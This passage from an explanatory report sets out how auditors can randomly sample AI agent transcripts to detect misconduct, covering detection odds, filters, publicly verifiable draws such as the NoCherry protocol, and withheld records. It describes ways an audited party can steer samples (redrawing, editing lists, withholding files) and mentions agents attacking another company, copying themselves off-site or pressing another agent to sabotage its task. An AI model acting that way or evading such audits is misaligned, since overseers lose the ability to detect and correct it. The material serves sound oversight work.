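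An auditor can also make transcripts with signs of trouble more likely to be selected. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests looking at runs that had tool errors or came close to a message limit, and at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, where the model may have found an unintended shortcut. If these transcripts are five times as likely to be selected as ordinary ones, the auditor gives each a fifth of the weight when estimating the overall rate.

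### Transcripts that resemble one another

Developers often launch many agents at once on the same task. The agents in such a batch tend to behave alike because they have the same instructions and tools, and they may communicate with each other, as the agents in the OpenAI incident did. An auditor therefore usually learns less from the twentieth transcript in a batch than from the first.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation. At zero, two transcripts from the same batch are no more alike than two from different batches, and at one, they always agree on whether misconduct occurred. If the auditor reads *m* transcripts from each batch and the correlation is *r*, the sample is worth its actual size divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. Suppose the auditor reads 20 transcripts from each of 15 batches, 300 in all, and the correlation is 0.2:

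300 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 300 ÷ 4.8 = 62.5

The 300 transcripts provide about as much information as 63 independent ones. If all of them are clean, the auditor can rule out only rates above about 4.7%, compared with 1% for 300 independent transcripts. This is an approximation, because the formula describes how precisely a sample measures a rate, but reading many transcripts from each batch does reduce what the sample can show. Reading five transcripts from each of 60 batches would be equivalent to reading about 167 independent ones, and reading one from each of 300 batches would avoid the loss. Mohl and colleagues assume independent transcripts, so an auditor who reads many from each batch would need more than the 75 or 120 they calculate.

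Clustering doesn't reduce the chance of detection if the auditor draws transcripts individually at random from the full list. The 86.9% chance in the running example would be the same if all 100 bad transcripts came from one batch. Clustering can reduce the chance when auditors choose whole batches, or several transcripts from each, because the files are easier to export that way or because readers need time to understand each task. IAASA says that a block of neighbouring items is rarely a suitable sample for conclusions about a whole population, since neighbouring items usually resemble one another.

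Choosing batches first and then transcripts within them is called two-stage sampling. If every batch is equally likely to be chosen and the auditor reads 20 transcripts from each chosen batch, a transcript in a batch of 40 is 50 times as likely to be read as one in a batch of 2,000. To give every transcript an equal chance, the auditor can choose batches with probability proportional to their size and then read the same number of transcripts from each.

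When transcripts are too long to read in full, auditors can also sample in two stages, first choosing transcripts at random and then choosing passages within each one. If a bad transcript has 100 passages and only one is incriminating, an auditor who reads ten at random has a 10% chance of reading that passage. This has the same effect as a recognition rate of 10%, so finding a 1% problem takes 2,995 transcripts instead of 299. Either way, the auditor reads about 30,000 passages.

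If the misconduct is spread over ten of the 100 passages, however, partial reading is much more efficient. The ten passages the auditor reads from each transcript will include at least one that contains misconduct about 67% of the time, so 446 transcripts, or 4,460 passages, are enough. These figures assume that each passage makes sense by itself. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* recommends also reading the surrounding context, for example five turns before and after the moment of interest.

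### Checking what an automated filter leaves out

Developers with millions of transcripts usually rely on software to flag the suspicious ones. Suppose a filter searches 1,000,000 transcripts and flags 2,000, and reviewers confirm misconduct in 500 of those. From the flagged transcripts alone, the company could truthfully report that it searched every transcript and found 500 cases of misconduct.

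The auditor then draws 3,000 of the 998,000 unflagged transcripts at random and finds three bad ones, or 0.1%. At that rate, the unflagged transcripts would contain about 1,000 bad ones that the filter missed. The best estimate of the total is therefore about 1,500, of which the filter caught a third.

That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only three bad transcripts. The 95% interval for the number of missed cases runs from roughly 200 to 2,900, so the filter may have caught anywhere from about 15% to 70% of all cases. If the auditor read 30,000 unflagged transcripts and found 30 bad ones, the interval would narrow to about 670 to 1,430. Even if all 3,000 transcripts in the original sample had been clean, the filter could still have missed almost 1,000 cases.

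Reading only the flagged transcripts can make misconduct look more or less common than it is. Like a keyword search, the filter selects for misconduct, so 25% of the flagged transcripts are bad, compared with about 0.15% of all transcripts. More worryingly, a developer can make its record look better by using a worse filter. If the filter had caught only 100 of the bad transcripts, the report would show 100 cases instead of 500, even though the agents had behaved the same way.

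Filters can also miss an entire kind of misconduct. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested automated detectors on agents whose work contained planted faults. One detector's rule could not represent an agent quietly replacing a faulty value, which happened in 10% to 85% of the cases with a clear answer. In another case, the software read the 142 in the subtraction 200-142-16 as −142, so it missed that the agent had reused a faulty 142. An auditor who adjusted the filter using only the transcripts it had flagged would probably not find either problem.

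Mohl and colleagues combined the two kinds of sample when they tested their scanners. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts, then weighted each result by the number of transcripts it represented. In their test for ambiguous instructions about answer format, one scanner had flagged 14 of the 20 transcripts that people confirmed were flawed, an unweighted recognition rate of 70%. But the six it missed came from a much larger group of mostly unread transcripts, so weighting lowered the estimated rate to 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%.

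Financial auditing standards support this combination. Under AS 2315, auditors should examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, and sample from the rest. Someone auditing an AI system can likewise read every flagged transcript and sample from the unflagged ones, as long as the report gives separate results for each group.

### Rules that people can predict

People who know which records an auditor will read can hide things in the others. In March 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged HealthSouth, a healthcare company, and its chief executive with fraud (*HealthSouth Corporation and Richard M. Scrushy*, 2003). The SEC alleged that the company had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999 and had invented assets to balance the books. By the third quarter of 2002, the invented assets allegedly came to about $800 million,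 or roughly 10% of the company's total assets.

The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* alleges that HealthSouth knew its outside auditors questioned additions to a facility's fixed assets only above a certain dollar amount, so it hid these assets by spreading the false entries over many facilities and keeping each one below that amount. According to the complaint, it also varied the entries because equal increases would have looked suspicious. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, settled the case for $81 million (SEC, 2007).

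According to the SEC, the threshold meant that auditors would never question small additions. Both sampling standards require every item in the population to have a chance of selection. If the auditors had drawn 60 dollars at random from the company's total assets, at least one would have belonged to a false entry about 99.8% of the time. But sampling alone might not have exposed the fraud. When auditors did question one false entry, the company allegedly altered a genuine invoice from another facility to support it, so auditors also need to check that records are authentic.

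A rule in an AI audit can be just as easy to avoid. If auditors read only transcripts longer than a million tokens, staff could split a risky job into several shorter runs. If they search for certain words, an agent that has learned the list could use different ones. Even reading every 50th transcript can produce a misleading sample. IAASA warns auditors who select at regular intervals to check that the interval doesn't match a pattern in the records. If a developer launches agents in groups of 50 and the first in each group only tests the connection, the auditor could read hundreds of connection tests and nothing else.

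Auditors can keep using thresholds and searches, which are often good ways to find problems, and add a random sample of the records these exclude. They can publish this plan in advance without weakening it, as long as nobody can predict which records will be selected or keep redrawing the sample until they get one they like.

### When one bad record would be a catastrophe

Random sampling is a poor way to find a single record. If only one of the 10,000 transcripts shows a catastrophic act, such as an agent copying itself to a computer outside the company, a sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including it. Auditors would have to read 9,500 transcripts to have a 95% chance. Karamuk and colleagues give a similar comparison, in which a sample of 10% of the records has a better than 99% chance of including at least one bad record if there are fifty, but only a 10% chance if there is one.

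An auditor looking for such an event should examine every record that could contain it, and can narrow the search by asking what the agent would have needed. If only 300 of the 10,000 transcripts come from agents with administrator access, reading all 300 takes about as long as reading a random sample of 299. The readers would also find any misuse of that access that they can recognise, provided the list of agents with access is complete.

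For the remaining transcripts, a filter that recognises 70% of such acts and runs on every transcript has a 70% chance of flagging the one that matters, compared with 2% for a random sample. However, the auditor would have to test the filter on staged examples, because there may be no real ones to use.

The auditor can also start from the damage and trace it back to the records, as in a completeness test. For example, Hugging Face detected and disclosed the July attack on its systems before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. This approach works only if the agent's actions left evidence outside the transcript, so developers also need controls that stop an agent before it acts.

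## Drawing the sample so that nobody can steer it

All of these detection rates assume that the records the auditor reads are chosen purely at random. The work needed to guarantee this depends on who has to be convinced.

If nobody but the auditor needs to be sure that the draw was fair, the auditor can generate random numbers on a computer the developer has never touched, keep them secret until the developer has committed to a fixed set of records, and then ask for the records with those numbers. The developer can neither influence nor predict the draw, but everyone else has to trust the auditor. Readers of METR's report, for example, must take METR's word that it drew its 100 messages at random. Karamuk and colleagues see the same weakness in TRUCE, an earlier system for checking the quality of secret test questions. The auditor in TRUCE uses its own random numbers to choose which questions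 to open, so nobody else can check the choice afterwards.

A draw that outsiders can check also protects the auditor. A developer that dislikes a finding might claim that the auditor sought out the worst transcripts, and critics might claim that an auditor paid by the developer avoided them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public source of random numbers partly for this reason. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* says the project's goals include preventing auditors from biasing a selection, or being accused of it, and preventing the people under audit from knowing the selection in advance.

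### List and rule before randomness

A publicly checkable draw has three stages:

1. The developer numbers every record and publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the whole list without revealing it.
2. The auditor publishes the selection rule, which names the sample size, a public random value that does not exist yet, and the exact arithmetic for turning that value into record numbers.
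3. The random value appears, and anyone can work out which records the developer must produce.

The rule may be set before the commitment, but both must be fixed before anyone knows the value. A developer that knows the value before it fixes the list can calculate which 200 numbers will be drawn and assign them to clean transcripts.

A developer that can still edit the list afterwards can steer the sample just as easily. If it deletes the top entry, every later transcript moves up one place, and the 200 numbers point to a different set. Each further deletion gives another set. In the running example, roughly one set in eight would contain no bad transcripts.

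Someone can also steer the sample if the rule for drawing it is incomplete. Once the random value is known, they can try reading its digits backwards, or in longer blocks, until the sample suits them. Brandão observed in *Randomness Beacon Applications* (2021) that a publicly auditable process needs a precisely specified procedure as well as randomness.

Colorado's election rules require this order. After each statewide election, officials carry out a risk-limiting audit, in which they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine count and keep drawing ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported result is right. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), most counties must upload hashes of their ballot manifest and of the machine's record of each ballot by the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, at a meeting announced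 at least a week ahead, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a number of at least 20 digits, called the seed. The state publishes the seed immediately. The rule specifies beforehand which program turns the seed into ballot numbers, and the state must publish the selected ballots before midnight. A county that wanted to doctor its records would therefore have to do so three days before anyone knew which ballots the audit would examine.

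### A small draw by hand

The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) gives the seed from that year's dice: 54023377576816319259.

Suppose an AI developer had committed to the 10,000 transcripts in the running example, numbered 0000 to 9999, before the meeting, and the auditor's rule was to split the seed into four-digit blocks from left to right. The blocks are 5402, 3377, 5768, 1631 and 9259, so the auditor would read the five transcripts with those numbers. Anyone who applied the rule to the seed would get the same five.

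If the list had only 8,000 transcripts, numbered 0000 to 7999, there would be no transcript 9259, so the auditor should skip that block and move on to the next. Subtracting 8,000 and reading transcript 1259 instead would give transcripts 0000 to 1999 two chances of selection each and the others only one. A developer that knew the auditor did this could give all its bad transcripts numbers above 1999, which would cut each one's chance of selection by a fifth.

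Twenty digits give only five record numbers, and the auditor needs 200. A computer can generate more numbers from the seed by hashing it together with a counter that goes up by one each time. Each hash is a very large number that nobody could have predicted without the seed. The computer divides it by the number of records left and uses the remainder as a place on the list.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a procedure of this kind for choosing the ten voting members of its nominations committee from a pool of volunteers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) works through an example with 25 invented names. The first hash leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 25. Because remainders start at zero, this selects the 17th name, Lee. Lee is then removed from the list, and the next hash leaves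 a remainder of 6 when divided by 24, which selects the seventh remaining name, Doc. The computer continues until it has ten names, and can keep going to supply substitutes in a fixed order. An auditor would repeat the same two steps 200 times.

Eastlake also says that if it is unclear whether a volunteer is eligible, the organisers should leave the name on the list, keep the numbering unchanged, and skip that person if the draw selects them and they turn out to be ineligible. The dispute then affects at most one place in the sample, whereas removing the name after publication could change every selection. An auditor could treat runs of doubtful status, such as those that crashed in the first second, in the same way.

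### Dice and lotteries

Dice are cheap, and people can understand them without knowing cryptography. At a public event in Georgia in May 2026, twenty participants each rolled one digit of the seed (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, 2026). Texas used dice in November for its first statewide risk-limiting audit, of a US Senate race with about 10 million ballots. The state broadcast the selection live, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026).

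It matters who rolls the dice. In Pennsylvania, ten state employees rolled them on a livestream, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). A viewer has to trust that none of them could control a die. Controlling just the last digit would be enough to do damage. Someone who had seen the first 19 digits of a seed could work out the ten samples that the ten possible last digits would produce. In the running example, each sample has about a 13% chance of being clean, so at least one would be clean about 76% of the time. Cheating this way would take a fast computer and a skilled hand, and it becomes much harder if the organisers pick the rollers from the audience, as Colorado does.

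Eastlake likewise warns that if several sources are combined and most of the randomness comes from the early ones, someone with slight influence over the last can calculate which outcome they want and push towards it. The last source should therefore be strong by itself, and Eastlake recommends a government lottery. Lottery operators take great care over their draws, and anyone who rigged one would almost certainly want the prize money.

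A single four-digit lottery number would be too short, however. A developer could run all 10,000 possible draws in advance and give its bad transcripts the ID numbers that came up least often.

Stock prices have caused trouble because a suspended share, a merger or a change in how an exchange rounds its figures can cause disputes over which number counts. Eastlake advises using three or four sources at most, since each one adds a chance of delay or cancellation. The organisers should also avoid any figure they could influence, such as attendance at their own meetings. For an AI audit, this would rule out figures such as the developer's daily user count.

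Rolling dice in public still proves little if nobody can tell when officials finalized the list they were sampling from. After Georgia's runoff in June 2026, officials published the file of machine tallies from which they had drawn the audited batches. The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) invites readers to hash the file and compare the result with a tweet from 3:58 p.m. on 25 June, but it doesn't give the time of the dice rolls. A matching hash shows that the tallies have not changed since the tweet, but it rules out changes made in response to the draw only if the tweet came before the rolls.

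### Randomness beacons

Dice and lotteries suit an audit that happens once or twice a year. For frequent draws, an auditor can use a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes random values on a schedule.

The NIST beacon issues 512 random bits about once a minute, combining the output of at least two generators. It signs and timestamps each value and links it by hash to the earlier ones, so NIST could not replace an old value without being noticed. The main weakness is that users depend on one organisation. In NIST's draft specification, each issue also contains a commitment to the random value in the next one. That value therefore exists before its release, and an insider might be able to see it early.

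That advance commitment makes it safer to combine beacons. If two operators have both committed to their next values, neither can adjust its own to suit the other's. But the operator that publishes last can calculate the combined result first and, if it dislikes the result, claim a technical fault and publish nothing. The selection rule needs to specify in advance what happens in that case.

The drand network does not depend on a single operator. According to Verdict, a group of organisations called the League of Entropy generates each value jointly, and the network can keep running if some of them have an outage. A value can be computed only when a set number of operators, the threshold, have contributed, so a smaller group cannot learn it early. Each round has only one valid value, so even a large group of dishonest operators could not choose it. But if enough of them colluded, they could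 learn future values in advance and pass them to a developer that had not yet fixed its list.

In 2025 researchers reported a beacon based on quantum physics, the University of Colorado Randomness Beacon, or CURBy. It measures entangled particles, and the pattern of results gives evidence that nobody could have determined the values beforehand. Quantum Computing Report says that CURBy ran more than 250,000 such trials a second and produced a verifiable value in 99.7% of attempts over its first 40 days. An auditor who used it would need a rule for when an attempt fails. CURBy also relies partly on drand, because it uses a drand value to turn its raw measurements into the final number.

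CURBy gives stronger evidence of unpredictability than a lottery does, but few auditors need it. A developer that wants a favorable sample is much less likely to predict a well-run lottery than to change its list late or repeat the draw, and a better source of randomness doesn't prevent those tactics.

Some public values are unsuitable for drawing the sample even though nobody owns them. Karamuk and colleagues rule out the Ethereum blockchain's random values because the participants who propose the last blocks in each period can bias them.

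### The NoCherry protocol, step by step

Karamuk and colleagues at the company Forest AI designed NoCherry, a protocol that combines a commitment, a beacon and independent witnesses. They published it as a preprint in November 2026. They use it mainly to audit secret benchmark questions, but it would work the same way for the 10,000 transcripts in the running example.

The developer hashes each transcript, mixes in a secret salt, and hashes the result again. It puts the 10,000 salted hashes in a list and adds the sampling rate (here 2%), the name of the audit, and the number of the beacon's current round, which Karamuk and colleagues call the anchor round. The developer then signs all of this with its digital key. Any later change to a transcript, the order of the list or the sampling rate would produce a different commitment.

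It sends the package at once to several servers run by independent organisations. Each server checks the signature and records the arrival time, but never sees the transcripts. The value issued two rounds after the anchor round will select the sample, and a server must refuse any package that arrives too close to when that value is issued.

Drand's quicknet service, which NoCherry uses, issues a value every three seconds. If the anchor round is at 12:00:00, the selecting value is due at 12:00:06, and servers accept the package only until 12:00:05. The one-second gap allows for small differences between clocks. A server that receives the package at 12:00:05.5 must reject it rather than use a later round. Otherwise, the developer could get two valid draws from two servers and show only the one it preferred.

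When the beacon value appears, every server combines it with the hash of the commitment and calculates the same 200 transcript numbers. Each server then signs a receipt containing the commitment, its arrival time, the beacon value and the selected transcript numbers.

Finally, the developer hands over the 200 transcripts with their salts. Anyone who has these and the receipts can check the draw without contacting a server, even years later. They first confirm that the signatures are valid and that the beacon value is genuine and came after the registration time. Then they repeat the selection and hash each transcript to see whether it matches the list. If any of the 200 is missing, the check fails.

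NoCherry can also select each item independently with the same probability, so the sample size varies. Drawing a fixed number is usually better when misconduct is widespread. With 100 items, 50 of them bad, and a 1% sampling rate, a fixed draw of one item finds a bad one half the time. Item-by-item selection does so only 39.5% of the time, partly because it often selects nothing.

### Tests, costs and trust

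Karamuk and colleagues tested the anchor rule with three servers and the live beacon. Without the rule, servers that received the same package at slightly different times often used different beacon rounds. This happened in all 60 trials when the researchers spread the arrivals over three seconds. In almost every trial where the servers used different rounds, the two rounds also selected different items.

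With the rule in place, the researchers ran 630 trials, in which the servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions. All 807 used the correct round, and no two servers disagreed. Many of the refusals occurred because the researchers had deliberately delayed two-thirds of the trials to test whether servers would reject late packages. In the trials without an added delay, a developer that used its own clock to find the current round got all three receipts 126 times out of 140. One that relied on the latest value from a public relay, which often lagged, did so only 39 times out of 70.

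The checks take little computing time and add little data. On a laptop, checking a receipt for 100,000 items took about 0.1 seconds for a fixed-size draw, and checking 10,000 revealed items took 0.3 seconds. Hashing ran at 400 megabytes a second, so if the 10,000 transcripts averaged a million tokens each, or about four megabytes of text, hashing them all would take about a minute and a half. Each revealed item needed 291 bytes of data to check, so a sample of 200 would add less than 60 kilobytes to the transcripts.

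The tests ran on one local setup, so they don't show how delays across the internet would affect the servers, and nobody has yet used the current version in a real audit. Karamuk and colleagues also support their security claims with sketches of arguments rather than full proofs. The claims depend on several assumptions:

- The hash function, the digital signatures and the keyed function that picks the items are all secure.
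- Too few of the beacon's operators collude to reach the threshold.
- At least one of the servers whose receipts the auditor requires records arrival times honestly, with a clock accurate to within a second.

An auditor has the most control over the assumption about servers. A dishonest server could accept a commitment after the beacon value had appeared and sign a false, earlier time. Nobody could detect this from its receipt alone, and Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming something close to what they want to prove. Requiring receipts from several servers offers protection because all of them would have to sign false times. The auditor should therefore choose servers that do not depend on the developer or on one another. Three servers run by the developer's suppliers would offer much less protection than three run separately by a university, a standards body and a rival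 company.

### Repeated and abandoned draws

A developer can follow every step of NoCherry and still cheat by repeating the whole procedure. It might register the same 10,000 transcripts five times, changing the order or the salts so that each commitment gets its own draw, and then show the auditor whichever of the five samples has the fewest problems. The receipts, the beacon value and the hashes for that sample would all be genuine.

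If one honest draw has a probability *P* of including a bad record, all *g* secret draws include one with probability *P*ᵍ, so the developer escapes with probability 1 − *P*ᵍ. In the running example, *P* is 86.9%, so the developer's chance of escape is about 13% with one draw, 51% with five, and 76% with ten.

Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for 1,000 items and a 10% sample:

| Bad items in 1,000 | Chance of escape, one draw | Chance of escape, best of five |
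|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 88% |
| 50 | 0.45% | 2.2% |

With 50 bad items, the developer's chance of escaping detection rises about fivefold but stays small, because almost every sample of 100 contains at least one of them. Repeated drawing is therefore most useful for hiding rare misconduct, which is often what auditors of AI agents are looking for.

Secret redraws also make penalties less of a deterrent. Suppose a developer has one bad item and must provide a 10% sample, so an honest draw has a one in ten chance of including that item. If the developer cares only about its average gain, a penalty of at least nine times what it gains by cheating will deter it. If it can choose among five secret draws, it gets caught only when all five include the bad item, which happens once in 100,000 times. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that the penalty would then have to be at least 99,999 times the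 gain.

To fix this, the auditor and developer agree on one name for the audit before the draw. The name consists of the developer's signing key, a label and a sequence number, such as "internal coding agents, November 2026, draw 1". Each server refuses to register a second, different commitment under the same name. Because the auditor requires receipts from every server on an agreed list, one honest server is enough to block a second draw, even if all the others help the developer.

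The developer could still abandon a draw it dislikes. The beacon value is public, so the developer knows which transcripts it must produce as soon as the value appears, before the auditor has seen a receipt. If the sample looks bad, the developer could claim that one of the servers failed to respond and ask to start again under a new name. The excuse would be plausible, since some submissions made in good faith during the researchers' tests did not reach all three servers in time.

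The auditor should therefore query the servers directly for what they registered under the agreed name. If any server holds a commitment with the developer's signature, the audit must use that commitment, and the developer fails unless it produces the complete sample with all the receipts. The developer also fails if the servers hold two different commitments. The auditor may accept a new name only if every server responds and none has a commitment under the old name.

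This is harsh on an honest developer, who fails the audit if one server has a genuine fault. Much of the risk comes from leaving only a few seconds for registration. Karamuk and colleagues note that using a later round would give submissions more time to arrive. An audit that takes months could easily wait a day, which would let everyone confirm before the draw that all the servers had the same commitment.

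Even with one agreed name, a developer can draw trial samples under other names, since anyone can create a new signing key for free. These trial draws are useless if the auditor accepts only the name in the contract. The danger is greater when a developer publishes a sample on its own initiative, because no outside party fixed a name beforehand and readers cannot tell how many other samples the developer drew.

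An auditor who doesn't need to convince anyone else can get most of this protection with a simpler method. The developer gives the auditor one commitment, then both wait for a lottery draw or beacon value named in their contract. The developer cannot offer a second draw because the auditor holds only one commitment. NoCherry's servers are worth using mainly when outsiders also need to know that the auditor and the developer did not collude on the result.

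### Random checks of AI training

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order to check whether a company trained a model as it promised. A customer that pays a provider to adapt an existing model cannot see what the provider did, so the provider might skip work to save money, or interfere with the training so that the model gives particular wrong answers. Final test scores may not reveal this. In one experiment, the researchers interfered with the training of an image classifier and changed all ten predictions they had targeted, while its overall accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points.

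Under OVIG, the customer first publishes the starting model, the data and every setting, including the order of the training examples. The provider trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals, and publishes a Merkle root that covers all the saved states. Only after that does a beacon or a later block on a blockchain supply a random value. OVIG hashes this value together with the provider's commitments to choose which intervals to check. A committee repeats the training for those intervals from the saved states and compares its results with the provider's. Different chips give slightly different results even when everyone is honest, so the committee allows a margin that the researchers measured in advance on ten types of chip.

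In the researchers' tests, none of the attacks they tried passed the check in an interval that the committee repeated. They also modelled how much computing the checks would add to a run of one million steps. Saving the state every 2,000 steps divides the run into 500 intervals, and a 5% sample covers 25 of them. Checking these with a committee of five would add 14.3% to the computing the run needed.

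The odds are calculated the same way as for transcripts. If the provider cheated in 50 of the 500 intervals, a sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 93% of the time, but if it cheated in only one, the chance would be 5%. OVIG therefore requires a deposit, which the provider loses if it fails a check. Su and colleagues estimate that the deposit should be about $493 if the committee checks 5% of the intervals, and about $2,436 if it checks 1%. These figures are for adjusting 25 million of the parameters in a fairly small language model, a tiny job compared with training a leading one. The method also assumes that most of the committee is honest, and it does not keep the training data private from the committee.

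Training is easier to audit than a collection of transcripts because a provider cannot leave out an awkward interval without breaking the sequence. Each interval starts from the state in which the previous one ended, the first starts from the published model, and the last ends with the model the customer receives.

### Records that the developer never committed

Transcripts do not form a sequence of this kind. If the developer omits the overnight research service's transcripts and commits to the other 8,000, every hash will match, every receipt will be valid, and the beacon will select 200 of the 8,000 fairly.

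Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can show how good the committed items are but not that the developer left nothing out. They leave that question to other checks, as election officials do. The protocol does catch a developer that pads its list with hashes of nonexistent transcripts if the draw selects one of them, because the developer cannot produce the transcript.

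## Retrieving and reading the selected records

The draw gives the auditor 200 record numbers. The developer then has to find the matching files and hand them over, and it can still influence the sample by objecting to some of them.

The auditor should open a log before the first file arrives, with one line for each selected record number. The auditor then hashes each file as it arrives, compares the result with the commitment, and logs each record as produced, redacted or withheld. A produced record is complete and matches its hash. A redacted record arrives with passages removed. A withheld record never arrives in usable form, because the developer refuses to release it, has lost it, or sends a file that fails the hash check. For redacted and withheld records, the auditor should also log the reason and the name of the employee who made the decision. The developer should raise all its objections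 before the auditor shares any findings, because it would otherwise learn which records matter before deciding what to withhold.

### Why a withheld record keeps its place

If the developer withholds 12 of the 200 transcripts, drawing 12 replacements would undo the random draw. Suppose, as in the earlier example of missing records, that the developer withholds the only two bad transcripts in the sample. The auditor draws the next two transcripts from the same random sequence. About 98% of the time both will be clean, and the auditor will report 200 transcripts without misconduct. If a replacement is bad, the developer can withhold that one too, and a developer who could do this without limit would pass every time.

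This can happen even if nobody intends it. A legal department might block every transcript that names an outside company, to protect that company's confidential information. A transcript of an agent breaking into another company would almost always name that company, so the rule would remove almost all transcripts of break-ins, and harmless runs would replace them.

Financial auditors may replace a selected item only if the planned check does not apply to it. In that case, Australia's audit standard-setter, the AUASB, requires a replacement. For example, an AI auditor might draw the number of a run that staff cancelled before it started. The auditor can confirm from computing records that the run never took place, then move on to the next number in the draw. If the check does apply but the auditor can perform neither it nor a suitable alternative, the AUASB requires the auditor to count the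 item as a failure.

Routine data cleaning can also remove records from a sample. In an example from *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, researchers dropped empty and incomplete runs before looking for problems with a cybersecurity test. That made sense for their purpose, but an auditor who did the same when looking for misconduct would miss any run that staff stopped because of what the agent was doing.

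### How bad the missing records could be

Suppose the auditor receives and reads 188 of the 200 sampled transcripts and finds that one is bad. If all 12 withheld transcripts are clean, the bad share of the sample is 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5%. If all 12 are bad, it is 13 ÷ 200, or 6.5%. The report should give both figures. An auditor who reports only one in 188 is assuming that the withheld transcripts are bad at the same rate as the rest.

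Redactions can widen the range. If eight of the 188 transcripts have redactions large enough to hide misconduct, and the auditor found no misconduct in the rest of their text, the upper figure rises to 21 in 200, or 10.5%.

These limits apply only to the sample, so the auditor also has to allow for chance when drawing a conclusion about all 10,000 transcripts. With 95% confidence, one bad transcript in 200 is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.8%, and 13 are compatible with rates from 3.5% to 10.9%. The rate across all the transcripts could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. A larger sample would reduce the uncertainty due to chance but not to withholding. If the developer withheld 6% of a sample of 2,000, the lower and upper limits for the sample would still be six percentage points apart.

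Election auditors follow the same logic when they count a ballot they cannot find as a vote against the reported winner. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) proves that this keeps the risk of confirming a wrong result within the audit's limit, even if the list of ballots contains errors. Auditors do not need to know how many ballots are missing, as long as they have an upper limit on the total number of ballots.

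An AI auditor can use the same method when the developer's list may be incomplete. Suppose the list has 8,000 transcripts and independent records show at most 10,000 runs. The auditor draws 200 numbers between 1 and 10,000 and counts any number above 8,000 as a bad transcript. About 40 of the draws would be above 8,000, so the worst case would be about 20%, as in the earlier example of a list with 80% coverage. If the list were only 50 transcripts short of the upper limit, about one draw would fall on a missing transcript. Bañuelos and Stark warn that the method doesn't help without a reasonably tight upper limit.

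An auditor can count a missing record as bad without accusing anyone of hiding it. *MERGE* (2024), a proposal for voting in person at remote locations, applies this rule to paper ballots delayed or lost in the mail.

### When an auditor may assume less than the worst

The PCAOB tells financial auditors checking an account balance that they need not examine missing items if counting every one as wrong would leave their conclusion unchanged. In the running example, an auditor with a tolerable rate of 5% could accept a sample with one bad transcript but not one with 13, so the auditor must look for other evidence about the 12 withheld transcripts. The PCAOB also expects auditors to consider what the reason why items are missing implies about the risk of fraud and the integrity of management.

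Auditors may be able to use other records to rule out some kinds of misconduct in the withheld runs. Suppose network logs that the agents could not edit show that nine of the 12 runs never connected to anything outside their test environment. Those nine cannot have broken into another company, so the upper figure for break-ins falls from 13 in 200 to four in 200, or 2%. The nine runs could still contain other kinds of misconduct.

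The auditor also need not assume the worst if the reason for the gap has nothing to do with what the transcripts contain. For example, if a disk failed a month before the draw and destroyed 6% of the transcripts from every product, the lost transcripts probably resemble the rest, and one in 188 is a fair estimate.

The auditor can partly test such an explanation, because the list should show the date, length and product of each withheld transcript. If nine of the 12 came from overnight research tasks, which make up a fifth of the population, the explanation would be hard to believe, because chance alone would produce nine or more about once in 16,000 times. The developer's assurance that the withheld transcripts are harmless should not change the figures, since the auditor cannot check it.

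### Four ways to show sensitive records

A developer may withhold fewer records if it can show them without losing control of them. The simplest way is to let the auditor read them on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI. METR saw the agents' full written reasoning, which OpenAI might not have let it take away. But the auditor cannot reopen a file after leaving. METR added some incidents to its report while off the premises and could not confirm the details. In one, other agents pressed an agent to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task. Judging from METR's notes, the agent seems to have agreed, but METR could not tell whether it ran the experiment.

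The developer also controls the machines, the length of the visit and what the auditor takes home. After the METR team's first visit, OpenAI sent the team a document containing the team's partly written draft and some of the material the team had collected. Auditors who work under these conditions should save the record number and exact passage behind each claim before they leave, and agree in advance that they may take these notes with them.

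The developer can instead remove personal details and let the auditor take the edited records off-site, as parties to lawsuits over chatbot logs also do. This gives the developer influence over what counts as personal. A server's address, for example, may identify a customer but also show whom an agent attacked. If the developer replaces each name with a consistent label, such as "Company A", the auditor can at least see when the same target reappears.

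Removing anything from a transcript also changes its hash. A developer can plan for this by hashing each message separately, with a salt, when it makes its commitment. If three of a transcript's 400 messages contain personal details, the developer hands over the other 397 and the hashes of those three. The auditor can then confirm that the developer changed nothing else and see where the gaps are.

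A second auditor can check the redactions by comparing the full and edited versions, using a random sample to save time. If the developer made 300 cuts and the second auditor finds that a random 60 were all justified, the first auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the cuts were unjustified. The developer could still influence the result by choosing a sympathetic second auditor or a loose definition of "justified", so both auditors should agree to the choice of second auditor and the definition before the sample is drawn.

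The fourth option is a secure computing environment, in which the auditor's software reads the full records but only approved results can leave. The software can check every hash, so if the environment runs it faithfully, the developer cannot substitute a different file unnoticed. But a developer that reviews the results could block the passage that explains a finding and release only a total. This option works better for counting events than for judging what an agent was trying to do, because an auditor who notices something odd may need to read the surrounding records. Having an outside party host the environment would reduce the developer's control over the software and the results.

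### Redactions in METR's published report

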